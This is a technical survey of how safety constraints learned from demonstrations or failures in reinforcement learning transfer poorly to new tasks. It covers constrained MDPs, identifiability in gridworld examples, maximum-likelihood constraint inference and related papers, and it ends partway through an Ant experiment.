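# How learned safety constraints fail in new tasks: false hazards, excess caution and missed dangers

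## Learned safety constraints and what it means for them to transfer badly

A safety constraint is a rule about what an agent may do while it pursues a goal. Engineers write some of these rules by hand, such as a limit on the torque in a robot's joints. Other rules are hard to write down, so researchers have the agent learn them from data, either from the behaviour of an expert who already obeys them or from the agent's own failures. The agent can then apply a rule learned in one task (the source task) to another (the target task). This sometimes works, but in other cases the agent avoids harmless things, gives up much of its reward for no gain in safety, or fails to avoid a danger that its training never covered.

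The standard example is set in a kitchen. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that a friend who offers to make toast doesn't need to be told not to break the plates, and that the same unspoken rule applies when the friend washes the dishes. A household robot needs this rule too, but its owner will probably forget to state it.

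### Rewards, costs and the price of a violation

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state $s$ describes the current situation, such as where a robot stands and what it holds. An action $a$ is what the agent does next, and the dynamics give the probability of each possible next state. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function $r(s,a)$ scores every step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

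A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which scores how much each step counts against the constraint, and a threshold $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

If costs are never negative and $d=0$, the constraint is hard, because any chance of a violation raises the expected cost above zero. With $d>0$ it is soft. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a soft constraint permits even very costly states if the agent reaches them rarely enough. If a collision costs 1 and the threshold is 0.1, a policy that collides in one run out of twenty satisfies the constraint.

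The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty. For a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

Since $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy, maximising this for a fixed $\lambda$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the multiplier as the penalty for violating the constraint. Algorithms raise the multiplier while expected cost exceeds the threshold and lower it when expected cost is below the threshold. Its resulting value therefore depends on how much reward a violation would bring.

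One more quantity explains a good deal of what goes wrong in transfer. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a \mid \pi), \qquad J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

The same identity holds for reward. The cost of a state the policy never visits is multiplied by zero, so an error in that cost, however large, does not change the total.

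### Two ways to learn a constraint

Inverse constraint learning infers an unknown constraint from demonstrations by an expert who respects it. Most versions also take the expert's reward as an input. The output is a cost function, or sometimes a function giving the probability that an action is allowed. Suppose an expert always walks round a rug although the direct path would earn more. If the expert is competent and the reward is known, something must rule out crossing the rug. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the inference exactly in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: an action that would earn more than the expert's, and that the expert never takes, must break the constraint, since otherwise the expert could have done better. This inference requires a known reward, because otherwise a dislike of rugs would explain the detour equally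 well. Even when the reward is known, many different constraints usually fit the same demonstrations.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) divides methods for learning constraints into two families. Methods from optimal control need few demonstrations but typically assume that the equations of motion and the form of the constraint are known. Methods from reinforcement learning drop those assumptions but need either exploration or recorded data from policies that may have violated the constraint. The paper's own method learns a local model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations alone and uses it to simulate the higher-reward behaviour that the expert passed up.

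The other way to learn a constraint is from the agent's own failures, without an expert. In *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), the agent first practises somewhere that failure is tolerable, such as a simulator, and receives a label $\mathcal{I}(s)$ that equals 1 in an unsafe state (the robot has fallen, the object has dropped) and 0 elsewhere. It uses this experience to train a safety critic, which takes a state and an action and estimates the discounted probability of failing later if the agent continues with a given policy. In the target task, the agent rejects any action whose estimate exceeds a chosen limit.

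The label "the robot has fallen" means the same thing on any floor, but the probability of falling, which the critic estimates, depends on the floor, the robot's legs and what the robot does next. Srinivasan and colleagues keep the label fixed between tasks and carry over the critic.

### Why anyone wants to reuse a constraint

The argument for reusing learned constraints is that rewards change from task to task, while rules such as "do not break the plate" mostly stay the same. Kim and colleagues formalize this by giving each task its own reward while all tasks share the same dynamics and safety constraints. If this assumption holds, a robot should have to learn the rule about plates only once. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) argued earlier for treating constraints separately from rewards, because a requirement that a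 car avoid pedestrians is more naturally expressed as a prohibition than as a penalty in the car's reward.

An agent could transfer its whole policy instead, as in some recent work on driving. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, trained a teacher on a simple highway, where its only reward was for moving, and had it intervene while a student learned to change lanes in traffic. The student crashed 75% less than a standard constrained learner and drove about 7% faster. But a policy mixes the safety rule with habits from the task it was trained on, which a constraint is meant to leave behind. Huang and colleagues had to fade the teacher out as the student became safer, because a teacher's actions can be safe but slow, or wrong for the new traffic.

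Yue and colleagues note that most work on inferring constraints evaluates them in the same environment that supplied the demonstrations, and they call transfer to new environments "largely unexplored". This gap is surprising because researchers so often give reuse as the reason for learning constraints.

### A transfer that worked

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the earlier successes, a method called MESC-IRL. It learns soft constraints as penalties on features of a step: which square of a nine-by-nine grid the agent occupies, which of eight moves it makes, and whether the square is blue, green or plain. The agent loses 4 points for each straight move and 50 for breaking a constraint, and earns 10 for reaching the goal, so a detour of 12 straight moves loses fewer points than one violation. One action in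 ten fails and becomes a random move.

To test transfer, Glazier and colleagues learned penalties on a base grid from 50 demonstrations. They then generated a new grid of the same size, with the start, goal, coloured squares and constrained squares in different places, and supplied 50 new demonstrations on it. One learner started from the old penalties and another from nothing. Averaged over 50 random grids, the learner with the old penalties earned more reward, behaved more like the demonstrator (as measured by KL-divergence, a distance between probability distributions), and converged faster.

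The result is encouraging, but it only supports using old constraints as a starting point. A penalty on blue squares or on a particular move can still apply when the layout changes, but a penalty on the square in the third row and fifth column no longer does, because the constrained squares have moved. The learner could use the 50 new demonstrations to correct constraints that no longer applied. A robot that must act in a new kitchen before anyone has shown it anything there has a harder problem, because it has no new demonstrations to learn from.

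Yue and colleagues came closer to that case. In four small gridworlds, they raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the rate of random moves from 5% to 10%, then trained agents under cost functions carried over from the source. The agents reached zero cost and matched the expert's reward. However, the tests changed only rewards and dynamics, and according to the kitchen argument, a good constraint should survive such changes.

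### Two kinds of error

*Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) defines negative transfer, for machine learning in general, as a learner predicting worse on the target task after learning from source data than it did before. For constraints, it is more useful to ask whether the target task goes worse with the transferred constraint than with the true one, or than with one learned from scratch. The first comparison measures how wrong the transferred constraint is, and the second measures whether transferring it was worthwhile. MESC-IRL did better in the second comparison.

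A hard constraint classifies states and actions as safe or dangerous. A learned one can wrongly forbid something safe (a false positive, or spurious hazard) or allow something unsafe (a false negative, or missed danger). A soft constraint instead assigns penalties, which can be too large or too small by varying amounts.

These errors leave different traces in an agent's performance. Write $c^*$ for the true cost function in the target task, $\hat c$ for the learned one, and $\pi_{c}$ for the best policy under a cost function $c$. Then

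$$\text{reward lost}=J_r(\pi_{c^*})-J_r(\pi_{\hat c}), \qquad \text{excess cost}=J_{c^*}(\pi_{\hat c})-d .$$

A spurious hazard on a good route forces the agent to take a detour or prevents it from reaching the goal. This lowers reward without improving safety, which is over-conservatism. A missed danger raises the excess cost once the agent has a reason to go there. It often raises reward too, because dangerous routes tend to be shorter, so anyone looking only at reward would mistake the failure for an improvement. The two errors can also combine when a spurious hazard blocks the safe route and pushes the agent onto an unsafe one.

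For this reason researchers report safety and reward side by side. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) measures safety under hard constraints by the violation rate, which is the number of violations divided by the length of the episode, and treats all rates below 1% as equally safe. Reporting both safety and reward matters even without transfer. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), two older constraint-inference methods ended one benchmark with costs of about 63, compared with about 49 for an agent trained with no constraint. On another benchmark the paper's own method, SafeQIL, cut cost by 76% but finished with slightly negative reward, so it would have looked like a plain success if only costs had been reported.

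Counting the errors directly is harder, and Glazier and colleagues count only false positives. They divide this count by the number of constraints, whereas an ordinary false positive rate divides by the number of safe cases, so their figure can't be compared directly with rates from other fields. They leave out false negatives because they consider it misleading to penalize the method for missing constraints that the data contain no evidence of, such as blocked squares in a corner that no demonstration or sensible path approaches.

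Ignoring errors in places the agent doesn't visit is reasonable within one task, but not across tasks, because a new goal may lie in one of those places. An error in the learned constraint affects a source-task score only if it changes the agent's occupancy measure, which describes where the agent goes. Suppose a robot has learned its constraint while making toast, and the constraint wrongly forbids the sink and wrongly allows the cabinet of wine glasses. Making toast requires neither, so the robot's reward is perfect and its violation rate is zero. If it is then asked to wash up and put the glasses away, it will refuse to approach the sink and will reach carelessly into the cabinet.

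Formal guarantees for the source task also don't ensure that a constraint will transfer. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough iterations, their single-task procedure finds a constraint under which the agent earns at least as much as the expert and is almost as safe. The proof does not require this to be the true constraint, and they argue that trying to recover the true one is a distraction on realistic problems. They are right about matching an expert in a single task, but a constraint intended for reuse has to meet a higher standard, so they go on to learn from several tasks at once.

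### What can change between tasks

Four kinds of change can expose such faults, and they call for different repairs.

A new task may change the reward or the starting position, sending the agent to new places while every hazard stays where it was. The true constraint is still correct, so any failure comes from errors in the learned constraint that had no effect in the source task, or from a penalty whose size suited only the old reward.

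A learned constraint may no longer keep a system safe if the system's dynamics change. A heavier vehicle needs more room to stop, so a following distance that was safe for a lighter one may be too short, even though the goal of avoiding a collision is the same. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraints inferred from demonstrations generally depend on the dynamics of the system they were learned from, and so need care before a different system uses them.

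The observable features that a constraint uses to identify danger may also change between tasks. If every hazard in the source task happened to be blue, a learner may forbid blue and then treat harmless blue squares in the target task as hazards. Features can also be missing from the source task. Liu and colleagues describe cars merging on a highway, where the safe gap is small in slow, dense traffic on a fine day and much larger at speed in bad weather. Demonstrations recorded only on fine days would not show a learner how rain changes the safe gap.

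Finally, the hazards themselves may differ, as when the new kitchen has a gas hob and the old one had none. Yue and colleagues allow for this in their theory by letting the true cost function vary between source and target. Their safety guarantee for hard constraints then covers only the tempting but forbidden actions common to both tasks, so it offers no protection from the hob.

Experiments often make several of these changes together. The new grids in the MESC-IRL test moved the goal, the colours and the constrained squares at once. This made the test demanding, but nobody can tell from the final reward which of the old penalties helped and which the new demonstrations had to undo.

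## Why demonstrations leave many constraints possible

More demonstrations of the same task may not narrow down the possible constraints, because many constraints can produce exactly the same behaviour, even when the expert is flawless and the reward is known. Researchers treat this as a problem of identifiability, which is whether one could determine the true constraint even with unlimited data of the same kind.

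### A grid of nine cells

In a 3-by-3 grid, an agent moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step and earns the most reward by reaching its goal quickly. An expert starts in the left-middle cell and must reach the right-middle cell. The direct route through the centre takes two steps, but the expert goes up, along the top row and down again, which takes four. Suppose that a hard constraint forbids certain cells and that the expert takes no more steps than the constraint requires.

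Before the demonstration, any of the nine cells could be off limits, which gives $2^9=512$ possible constraints. The expert visits five cells, so those are safe, and $2^4=16$ constraints remain. The two-step route would have been better, and the centre is the only cell on it that the expert did not visit, so the centre must be off limits. A route along the bottom row takes four steps, the same as the route over the top, so the expert's choice doesn't show whether the three bottom cells are safe. Each of them could be safe or off limits, which leaves $2^3=8$ possible constraints.

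Now move the goal to the bottom-middle cell and leave everything else as it was. The eight constraints lead to very different behaviour:

| Bottom cells off limits, besides the centre | Constraints | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-middle, with or without the others | 4 | Finds no route, because the goal itself is off limits |
| Bottom-left and bottom-right | 1 | Finds no route, because both approaches are closed |
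| Bottom-left only | 1 | Takes six steps, over the top and down the right side |
| Bottom-right only, or none | 2 | Takes two steps, through bottom-left |

If bottom-left is dangerous and the other two bottom cells are safe, the agent should take the six-step route. Under the largest of the eight constraints, which forbids the whole bottom row, it can't reach its goal. Under the smallest, which forbids only the centre, it walks into the dangerous cell. The same demonstration therefore allows both excess caution and a missed danger. The agent might reason that nobody would send it to a forbidden cell, which would rule out the four constraints in the top line of the table, but the other four still differ on whether bottom-left is forbidden.

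The count of eight also rests on assumptions that may not hold. If the expert sometimes takes twice as many steps as it needs, its detour is not evidence that the centre is forbidden, and 16 constraints fit. The count is also 16 if the expert might dislike the centre. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the assumption of a fully known reward restrictive, and instead learns personal reward weights for groups of experts alongside the constraints they all share. If the rule forbids moves and not cells, the demonstration shows only that either the step into the centre from the left or the step out to the right is forbidden. Entering the centre from above might be allowed.

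We can infer more from the demonstrations if we assume the expert chooses at random between equally good routes. A hundred trips over the top are then strong evidence that something blocks the bottom. Even so, seven of the eight constraints remain possible, because any one or more of the three cells could be blocked.

### The set of feasible cost functions

Yue and colleagues describe the general problem through a set of feasible cost functions, which they take over from Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The description depends on how much more reward an action would earn than the expert's own behaviour. Let $V^r(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from following the expert's policy in state $s$, and let $Q^r(s,a)$ be the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ once and follows the expert afterwards. The reward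 advantage is

$$A^r(s,a)=Q^r(s,a)-V^r(s).$$

Define $Q^c$ and $V^c$ in the same way for cost. A cost function is feasible if it meets these conditions in every state where the expert has a policy:

- For an action the expert takes, $Q^c(s,a)=V^c(s)$.
- For an action the expert never takes although $A^r(s,a)>0$, $Q^c(s,a)>V^c(s)$.
- For an action the expert never takes and for which $A^r(s,a)\le 0$, $Q^c(s,a)\le V^c(s)$.

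Under a hard constraint, the expert incurs no cost, so $V^c$ is zero. The conditions then assign a positive cost to tempting actions that the expert declines and zero cost to everything else, including what the expert does.

In the nine-cell grid, let the reward be 1 on reaching the goal and let $\gamma=0.9$. The expert reaches the goal on its fourth step and earns $0.9^3=0.729$. Stepping into the centre and then straight to the goal would earn 0.9, an advantage of 0.171, so this route must incur a cost. Going down and along the bottom would earn 0.729, an advantage of zero, so the conditions assign the bottom row zero cost, which leaves the smallest of the eight constraints.

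The demonstration doesn't justify that choice. In their proof, Yue and colleagues note that any cost on an unattractive action would leave the expert optimal under a hard constraint. They get zero because they define the feasible set to include only cost functions that penalise as few state-action pairs as possible. The definition in the 2025 paper requires only that the expert be optimal, and the condition on unattractive actions doesn't follow without the added requirement of minimality.

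Choosing the smallest set of constraints makes sense if the aim is to explain what the expert did with as few rules as possible. In a new task, it means assuming that places the expert had no reason to visit are safe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes the search for the smallest set as intractable, so methods use greedy approximations. The opposite approach is to forbid everything outside the expert's path, which Yue and colleagues describe as a trivial way to be safe that sacrifices reward.

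The 2024 paper also includes an informal argument that a route must break the constraint if it earns as much as the expert's route but does not overlap with it. This conflicts with the paper's formal conditions. In the grid, the informal argument would put at least one bottom cell off limits, whereas the formal conditions put none off limits. The informal argument holds only if the expert would sometimes use every equally good route, which the paper's definition of an optimal expert does not require.

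Soft constraints allow a weaker inference, since the expert is allowed some cost. If another action would earn more reward, the expert must already be at the cost threshold. Otherwise it could take that action with a small probability and earn more while staying within the threshold. Yue and colleagues also have to assume that the expert under a soft constraint never randomises between actions, because the cost of each action cannot be worked out from the average cost of a mixture.

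Their experiments show that a method can closely match an expert's behaviour without recovering every constraint. They ran six exploration strategies in four gridworlds and measured how closely the learned constraints overlapped with the true ones. The learned policies approached the expert's reward and cost in all four, but in two the overlap levelled off below a perfect match because some of the true constraints had no effect on the expert's best route. Further exploration of the same task would not have found them.

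### Using the routes an expert declined

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents an algorithm that uses the same reasoning that puts the centre off limits in the nine-cell grid. The algorithm is given the dynamics and the quantity the expert minimises, such as path length. It looks for trajectories that would have completed the expert's task with a lower value of that quantity. An optimal expert would have taken such a trajectory if it were safe, so each one must cross at least one unsafe cell.

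Divide the space into cells and let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Every demonstration and every cheaper trajectory then gives a condition:

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}} O(z)=0, \qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z)\ge 1 .$$

An integer program finds assignments of zeros and ones that satisfy all the conditions. To test whether a cell is certainly unsafe, the learner assumes it is safe and checks whether any solution remains. If none remains, every constraint that fits the data forbids that cell.

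Chou and colleagues tried this on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region, where the agent could also move diagonally. There are $2^{25}$ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. The grid was small enough to list all the cheaper paths, and the following numbers of sets remained consistent with the data:

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the cells the expert visited | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
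| Also using the cheaper paths it declined | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited, and each could be safe or unsafe, which gives 256 possible sets of unsafe cells. The demonstrator also declined paths that would have been better for the task, and these show that six of the eight cells are unsafe, as is at least one of the other two. Either or both of those two could be unsafe, so three sets remain. No further task could distinguish between these sets, because no better path passes through just one of the two cells.

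Adding a column to the nine-cell grid produces the same ambiguity. The direct route now crosses two unvisited cells in the middle row, and it is the only route shorter than the expert's. The learner can conclude that one of the two cells is unsafe, but it cannot tell which one.

In larger spaces the learner can't list every trajectory that scores better than the demonstration, so Chou and colleagues sample them with a method called hit-and-run. It starts from one better-scoring trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance without leaving the better-scoring set, and repeats. The learner can infer little about where the danger lies from a long trajectory, since any of its cells might be unsafe, so they resample short segments and keep the rest of the demonstration fixed. If the resampled trajectory contains only one cell the expert didn't visit,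 the learner can identify that cell as unsafe and discard up to half of the remaining constraints.

This need to isolate a single state limits what the method can learn. To prove a state unsafe, the learner needs a trajectory that scores better than the demonstration on the task objective and on which it already knows every other state to be safe. The states just before and after the unsafe state are therefore safe. If the agent moves at most $\Delta x$ per step, every state that the learner can prove unsafe lies within $\Delta x$ of the unsafe region's boundary. In continuous time, the learner can prove only states on the boundary unsafe.

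Not knowing the interior of the unsafe region would do no harm if the learner knew the whole outer layer and the agent's steps stayed the same length, but in practice the learner finds only part of the layer. An expert that minimises path length reveals little along a long straight edge, because no shorter path there enters the unsafe region at just one point. Chou and colleagues report that the provably unsafe set tended to be much smaller than the true one. An agent that avoids only proven hazards can therefore enter the unsafe region through gaps in the known layer.

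The method can also mark safe cells as certainly unsafe. This happened to some cells in an experiment with a simulated car moving in continuous time. The recorded points along a trajectory with a lower (better) objective value skipped the cell that was actually unsafe, so the method marked another cell that no demonstration had visited. Imperfect experts add further errors. For human drivers in a simulator, the researchers treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its objective value was less than 90% of the demonstration's, and assigned lower probabilities of being unsafe as the value rose above that. This experiment had the largest error of any they ran.

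A stronger assumption about the constraint can remove much of the ambiguity. On simulated hilly terrain, Chou and colleagues assumed that safety depended only on slope, and one demonstration was enough to recover the slope limit exactly. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, a 2020 follow-up, also describes constraints with a few parameters, but it no longer requires the demonstrations to be globally optimal or the expert's objective to be fully known. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) classifies a state as guaranteed safe or unsafe only when every parameter value that fits the data gives the same result.

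If the learner assumes that the hazard in the nine-cell grid is a single rectangle, only two of the eight constraints remain possible: the centre alone, or the centre with the cell below it. Both leave the bottom-left cell safe, so the learner has proved that cell safe even though the expert never visited it. If the true hazard has another shape, the proof no longer holds. Without an assumption of this kind, any unvisited cell could be unsafe, because adding it to the forbidden set never contradicts the data.

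### When the constraint is known and the reward is not

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the mirror image of this problem. Their learner knows the constraints and infers the expert's reward. The expert maximises $r^\top\mu-f(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is its occupancy measure and $f$ is a regulariser, typically one that favours varied actions. They prove that an expert with occupancy measure $\mu_E$ is optimal for a reward $r$ exactly when

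$$r\in\partial f(\mu_E)+\mathcal U+\mathcal C(\mu_E)+\mathcal E(\mu_E).$$

The term $\partial f(\mu_E)$ comes from the expert's observed behaviour, and the other terms are changes to the reward that leave that behaviour optimal. $\mathcal U$ contains changes of the form $\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\eta(s')]$, where $\eta$ is any function of the state and $s'$ is the next state. Along a trajectory these terms cancel except for the value at the start, so they don't change which policy is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even without constraints, behaviour identifies a reward only up to changes of this form. $\mathcal C$ adds rewards in proportion to the cost of any constraint whose limit the expert has reached. $\mathcal E$ lowers the reward of actions the expert never takes, and it disappears under entropy regularisation, which makes the expert take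 every action occasionally.

When a constraint is active, demonstrations may not reveal how much better one action is than another. Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2, with entropy regularisation, and may use the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit it would use it 88% of the time, so it settles at 75%, and it would do the same if the better action were worth 10. The demonstrations therefore show only that the two rewards differ by at least $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If the limit is then lifted, the expert would stay at 75% if the difference is 1.1, but would almost always take the better action if it is 10.

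Their theorem on generalisation gives the condition under which every reward the learner might recover leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true reward, for all dynamics close to the original and all constraint thresholds. If the regulariser is strictly convex and keeps every action in use, and some policy satisfies the constraints with some margin, this happens if and only if each of those rewards equals the true reward plus a constant.

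One direction is easy, since adding $k$ to every reward adds the same total to every policy. For the other direction, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour begin by loosening the thresholds until no constraint has any effect. This removes the freedom in $\mathcal C$, so a recovered reward can differ from the true one only by a potential in $\mathcal U$. Because $\mathcal U$ depends on the dynamics, a change that cancels under one set of dynamics may not cancel under another.

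The proof then uses two sets of dynamics whose potentials have only constants in common. Under the first, one action stays put and the other moves one state along a chain. Under the second, the two actions swap roles. With $n$ states, each set of potentials has dimension $n$ and together they span $2n-1$ dimensions, so their overlap has dimension $n+n-(2n-1)=1$. These dynamics may be far from the original ones, so the last step mixes a little of each into dynamics close to the original. The overlap stays this small whenever a certain determinant is nonzero. That determinant is a polynomial in the mixing weight with finitely many zeros, so arbitrarily small weights work. Any reward that is wrong by more than a constant therefore fails under some dynamics close to the original.

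Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a gridworld of 36 cells by learning rewards under two constraints and then removing the constraints. A learner that could assign any reward to each cell fell short of the optimum by about $2\times10^{-10}$ with the constraints and 0.0017 without them. When they restricted rewards to the 20 cells on the edge, which satisfied their condition for a unique answer, the shortfall stayed below $10^{-12}$. Another learner could assign any reward to each cell but had no knowledge of the constraints, so it could account for the expert's caution only through rewards. Its shortfall rose from 0.01 to 0.59 when the constraints were removed.

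### What carries over to inferred constraints

In the theorem, the constraint costs are known and fixed, and only the dynamics and thresholds change, so it does not show that a transferable constraint must be exact up to a constant. Adding a positive constant to a cost function raises every policy's total cost and can push a safe policy over the threshold, so the rule about constants would be wrong for costs. For a hard constraint, the learner needs to know only where costs are positive, not how large they are.

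The set $\mathcal E$ does apply directly if a penalty counts as part of the reward. Without entropy regularisation, a learner can add a penalty of any size to any action the expert never takes, and the expert remains optimal. This is the ambiguity in the bottom row of the nine-cell grid.

The theorem also sets a demanding standard by requiring success under every threshold and all nearby dynamics, whereas a particular robot may face only a few target tasks. If the next task in the grid runs from top-left to right-middle, all eight constraints give the same three-step route, so it doesn't matter which one the agent has learned. The ambiguity causes harm only when the constraints that fit the demonstrations give different best routes in the target task.

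Yue and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost when an inferred cost is used under changed dynamics but the true constraint stays the same. The bound grows with the error in the learned cost and with the difference between the dynamics. The proof assumes that the learned cost already performs well with the target task's reward under the old dynamics, and that every policy visits every permitted state with at least some minimum frequency. The expert in the nine-cell grid never enters the bottom row, so the guarantee does not cover that example. A demonstration of another task whose best route crosses that row could supply the missing information.

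## Treating places the expert never went as forbidden

Maximum-likelihood constraint inference, one of the standard ways to choose between constraints, forbids every place the expert never visited unless something limits it, though few researchers intend this. The method picks the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable, and forbidding an unvisited place almost always makes them more probable.

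### How forbidding a place raises the likelihood

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the method, assumes an expert who usually takes good routes and occasionally takes worse ones. In this maximum-entropy model, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ rises exponentially with its total reward $R(\xi)$. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, then

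$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if } \xi \text{ avoids } C, \qquad P(\xi\mid C)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how closely the expert follows the reward. The expert behaves randomly when $\beta$ is zero and approaches perfect behaviour as $\beta$ grows without limit. The normalising constant $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$ over all trajectories that avoid $C$, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

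Let $p_C$ be the total probability of the trajectories that touch $C$ before anything forbids them. Forbidding $C$ removes that probability and shares it out among the remaining trajectories. If there are $N$ demonstrations and all of them avoid $C$, their log-likelihood rises by

$$-N\log(1-p_C).$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the model gives the trajectories through $C$ any probability. Only a demonstration that breaks a constraint counts against it, by making the likelihood zero.

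Suppose a robot can cross a kitchen by four routes and loses one point per step, with $\beta=1$. Crossing over the rug takes two steps, going around the table on the left or the right takes four, and going through the pantry takes ten. The expert crosses once, by the left route.

| Routes forbidden | Probability of the left-hand route | Gain in log-likelihood from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
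| None | 10.6% | |
| Rug | 49.9% | 1.55 |
| Rug and right-hand side | 99.8% | 0.69 |
| Rug, right-hand side and pantry | 100% | 0.002 |

The expert gave up two points to avoid the rug, which is a good reason to forbid it. The only evidence against the right-hand side is a single choice between two equally good routes, and there is almost no evidence against the pantry. Yet forbidding any of the three raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry therefore warn that if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the likelihood is always highest when it forbids every combination missing from the demonstrations.

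### Stopping before everything is forbidden

Their algorithm avoids this by adding constraints one at a time. Each candidate is a single state, a single action or a single feature, such as green ground. The algorithm calculates what share of trajectories would touch each candidate at least once, discards any candidate that a demonstration touches, and forbids the remaining one with the largest share. It then recalculates the shares and repeats until another constraint would improve the match between predicted and demonstrated trajectories, measured by KL-divergence, by no more than a set threshold.

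After any number of steps, this greedy search is guaranteed to have removed at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same number of constraints would have removed. But the guarantee covers only how much probability the constraints remove, and a harmless place can account for a lot of it.

In the kitchen, the improvements in KL-divergence equal the gains in the table. With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, the algorithm forbids the rug and the right-hand side and then stops. It does so after one demonstration, because KL-divergence depends on the proportion of demonstrations that take each route, not on the number of demonstrations. On a nine-by-nine grid, they found that with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm learned many false constraints, even though the learned constraints predicted the demonstrations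 closely.

With a penalty of $\kappa$ for each constraint, the learner forbids $C$ only when $-N\log(1-p_C)>\kappa$, so the decision depends on the amount of data. With $\kappa=1$, one trip round the left of the kitchen is enough to forbid the rug but not the right-hand side. Forbidding the right-hand side would take a second trip by the left, and forbidding the pantry would take about 400 trips. Scobee and Sastry considered a penalty of this kind but chose the greedy search, which avoids comparing every combination of constraints.

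### What a preference for few constraints leaves out

The expert avoids the long route through the pantry whether or not the pantry is dangerous, so neither the penalty nor the threshold distinguishes a harmless pantry from a dangerous one. Forbidding a real hazard on such a route adds almost nothing to the likelihood.

In Scobee and Sastry's grid, for example, the agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and one of the true constraints bans diagonal moves up and to the left. The algorithm did not find this constraint after 100 demonstrations, because an agent heading for that goal would rarely make such a move anyway. If a later task put the goal up and to the left, the banned move would be the obvious one to make.

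The researchers recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm detected the obstacle but made both kinds of error, missing some of its squares and forbidding three squares outside it. A lower threshold would have captured more of the obstacle, at the risk of forbidding more of the empty floor.

### Constraints learned on a simulated ant

A list of forbidden states is impractical for a robot with continuous movements. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for allowed steps and near 0 for forbidden ones. Training alternates between teaching the agent the best policy it can learn under the current constraint and updating the network. Each update raises the network's output along the expert's trajectories and lowers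 it along the agent's, so the network comes to forbid whatever the agent does and the expert does not. An extra term penalises outputs below 1, which pushes the network to forbid as little as possible.

Anwar and colleagues trained the network on 45 demonstrations from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for moving away from its starting point. Ant could move backwards more easily than forwards, but the true constraint forbade any position with $x<-3$. They compared their method with two baselines. One was a plain classifier trained to separate the expert's trajectories from those of an agent that ignored the constraint. The other adapted GAIL, an imitation method in which a network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's while the agent learns to fool it. On Ant itself, the GAIL baseline and the new method both matched the expert.

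Anwar and colleagues then applied the constraints to two new agents, Ant with two of its legs disabled and a simple robot called Point. Point earned reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10, so about 40% of its ideal path lay in the forbidden region. Because Point has no legs, they retrained the constraint for this test using only the $x$ and $y$ coordinates.

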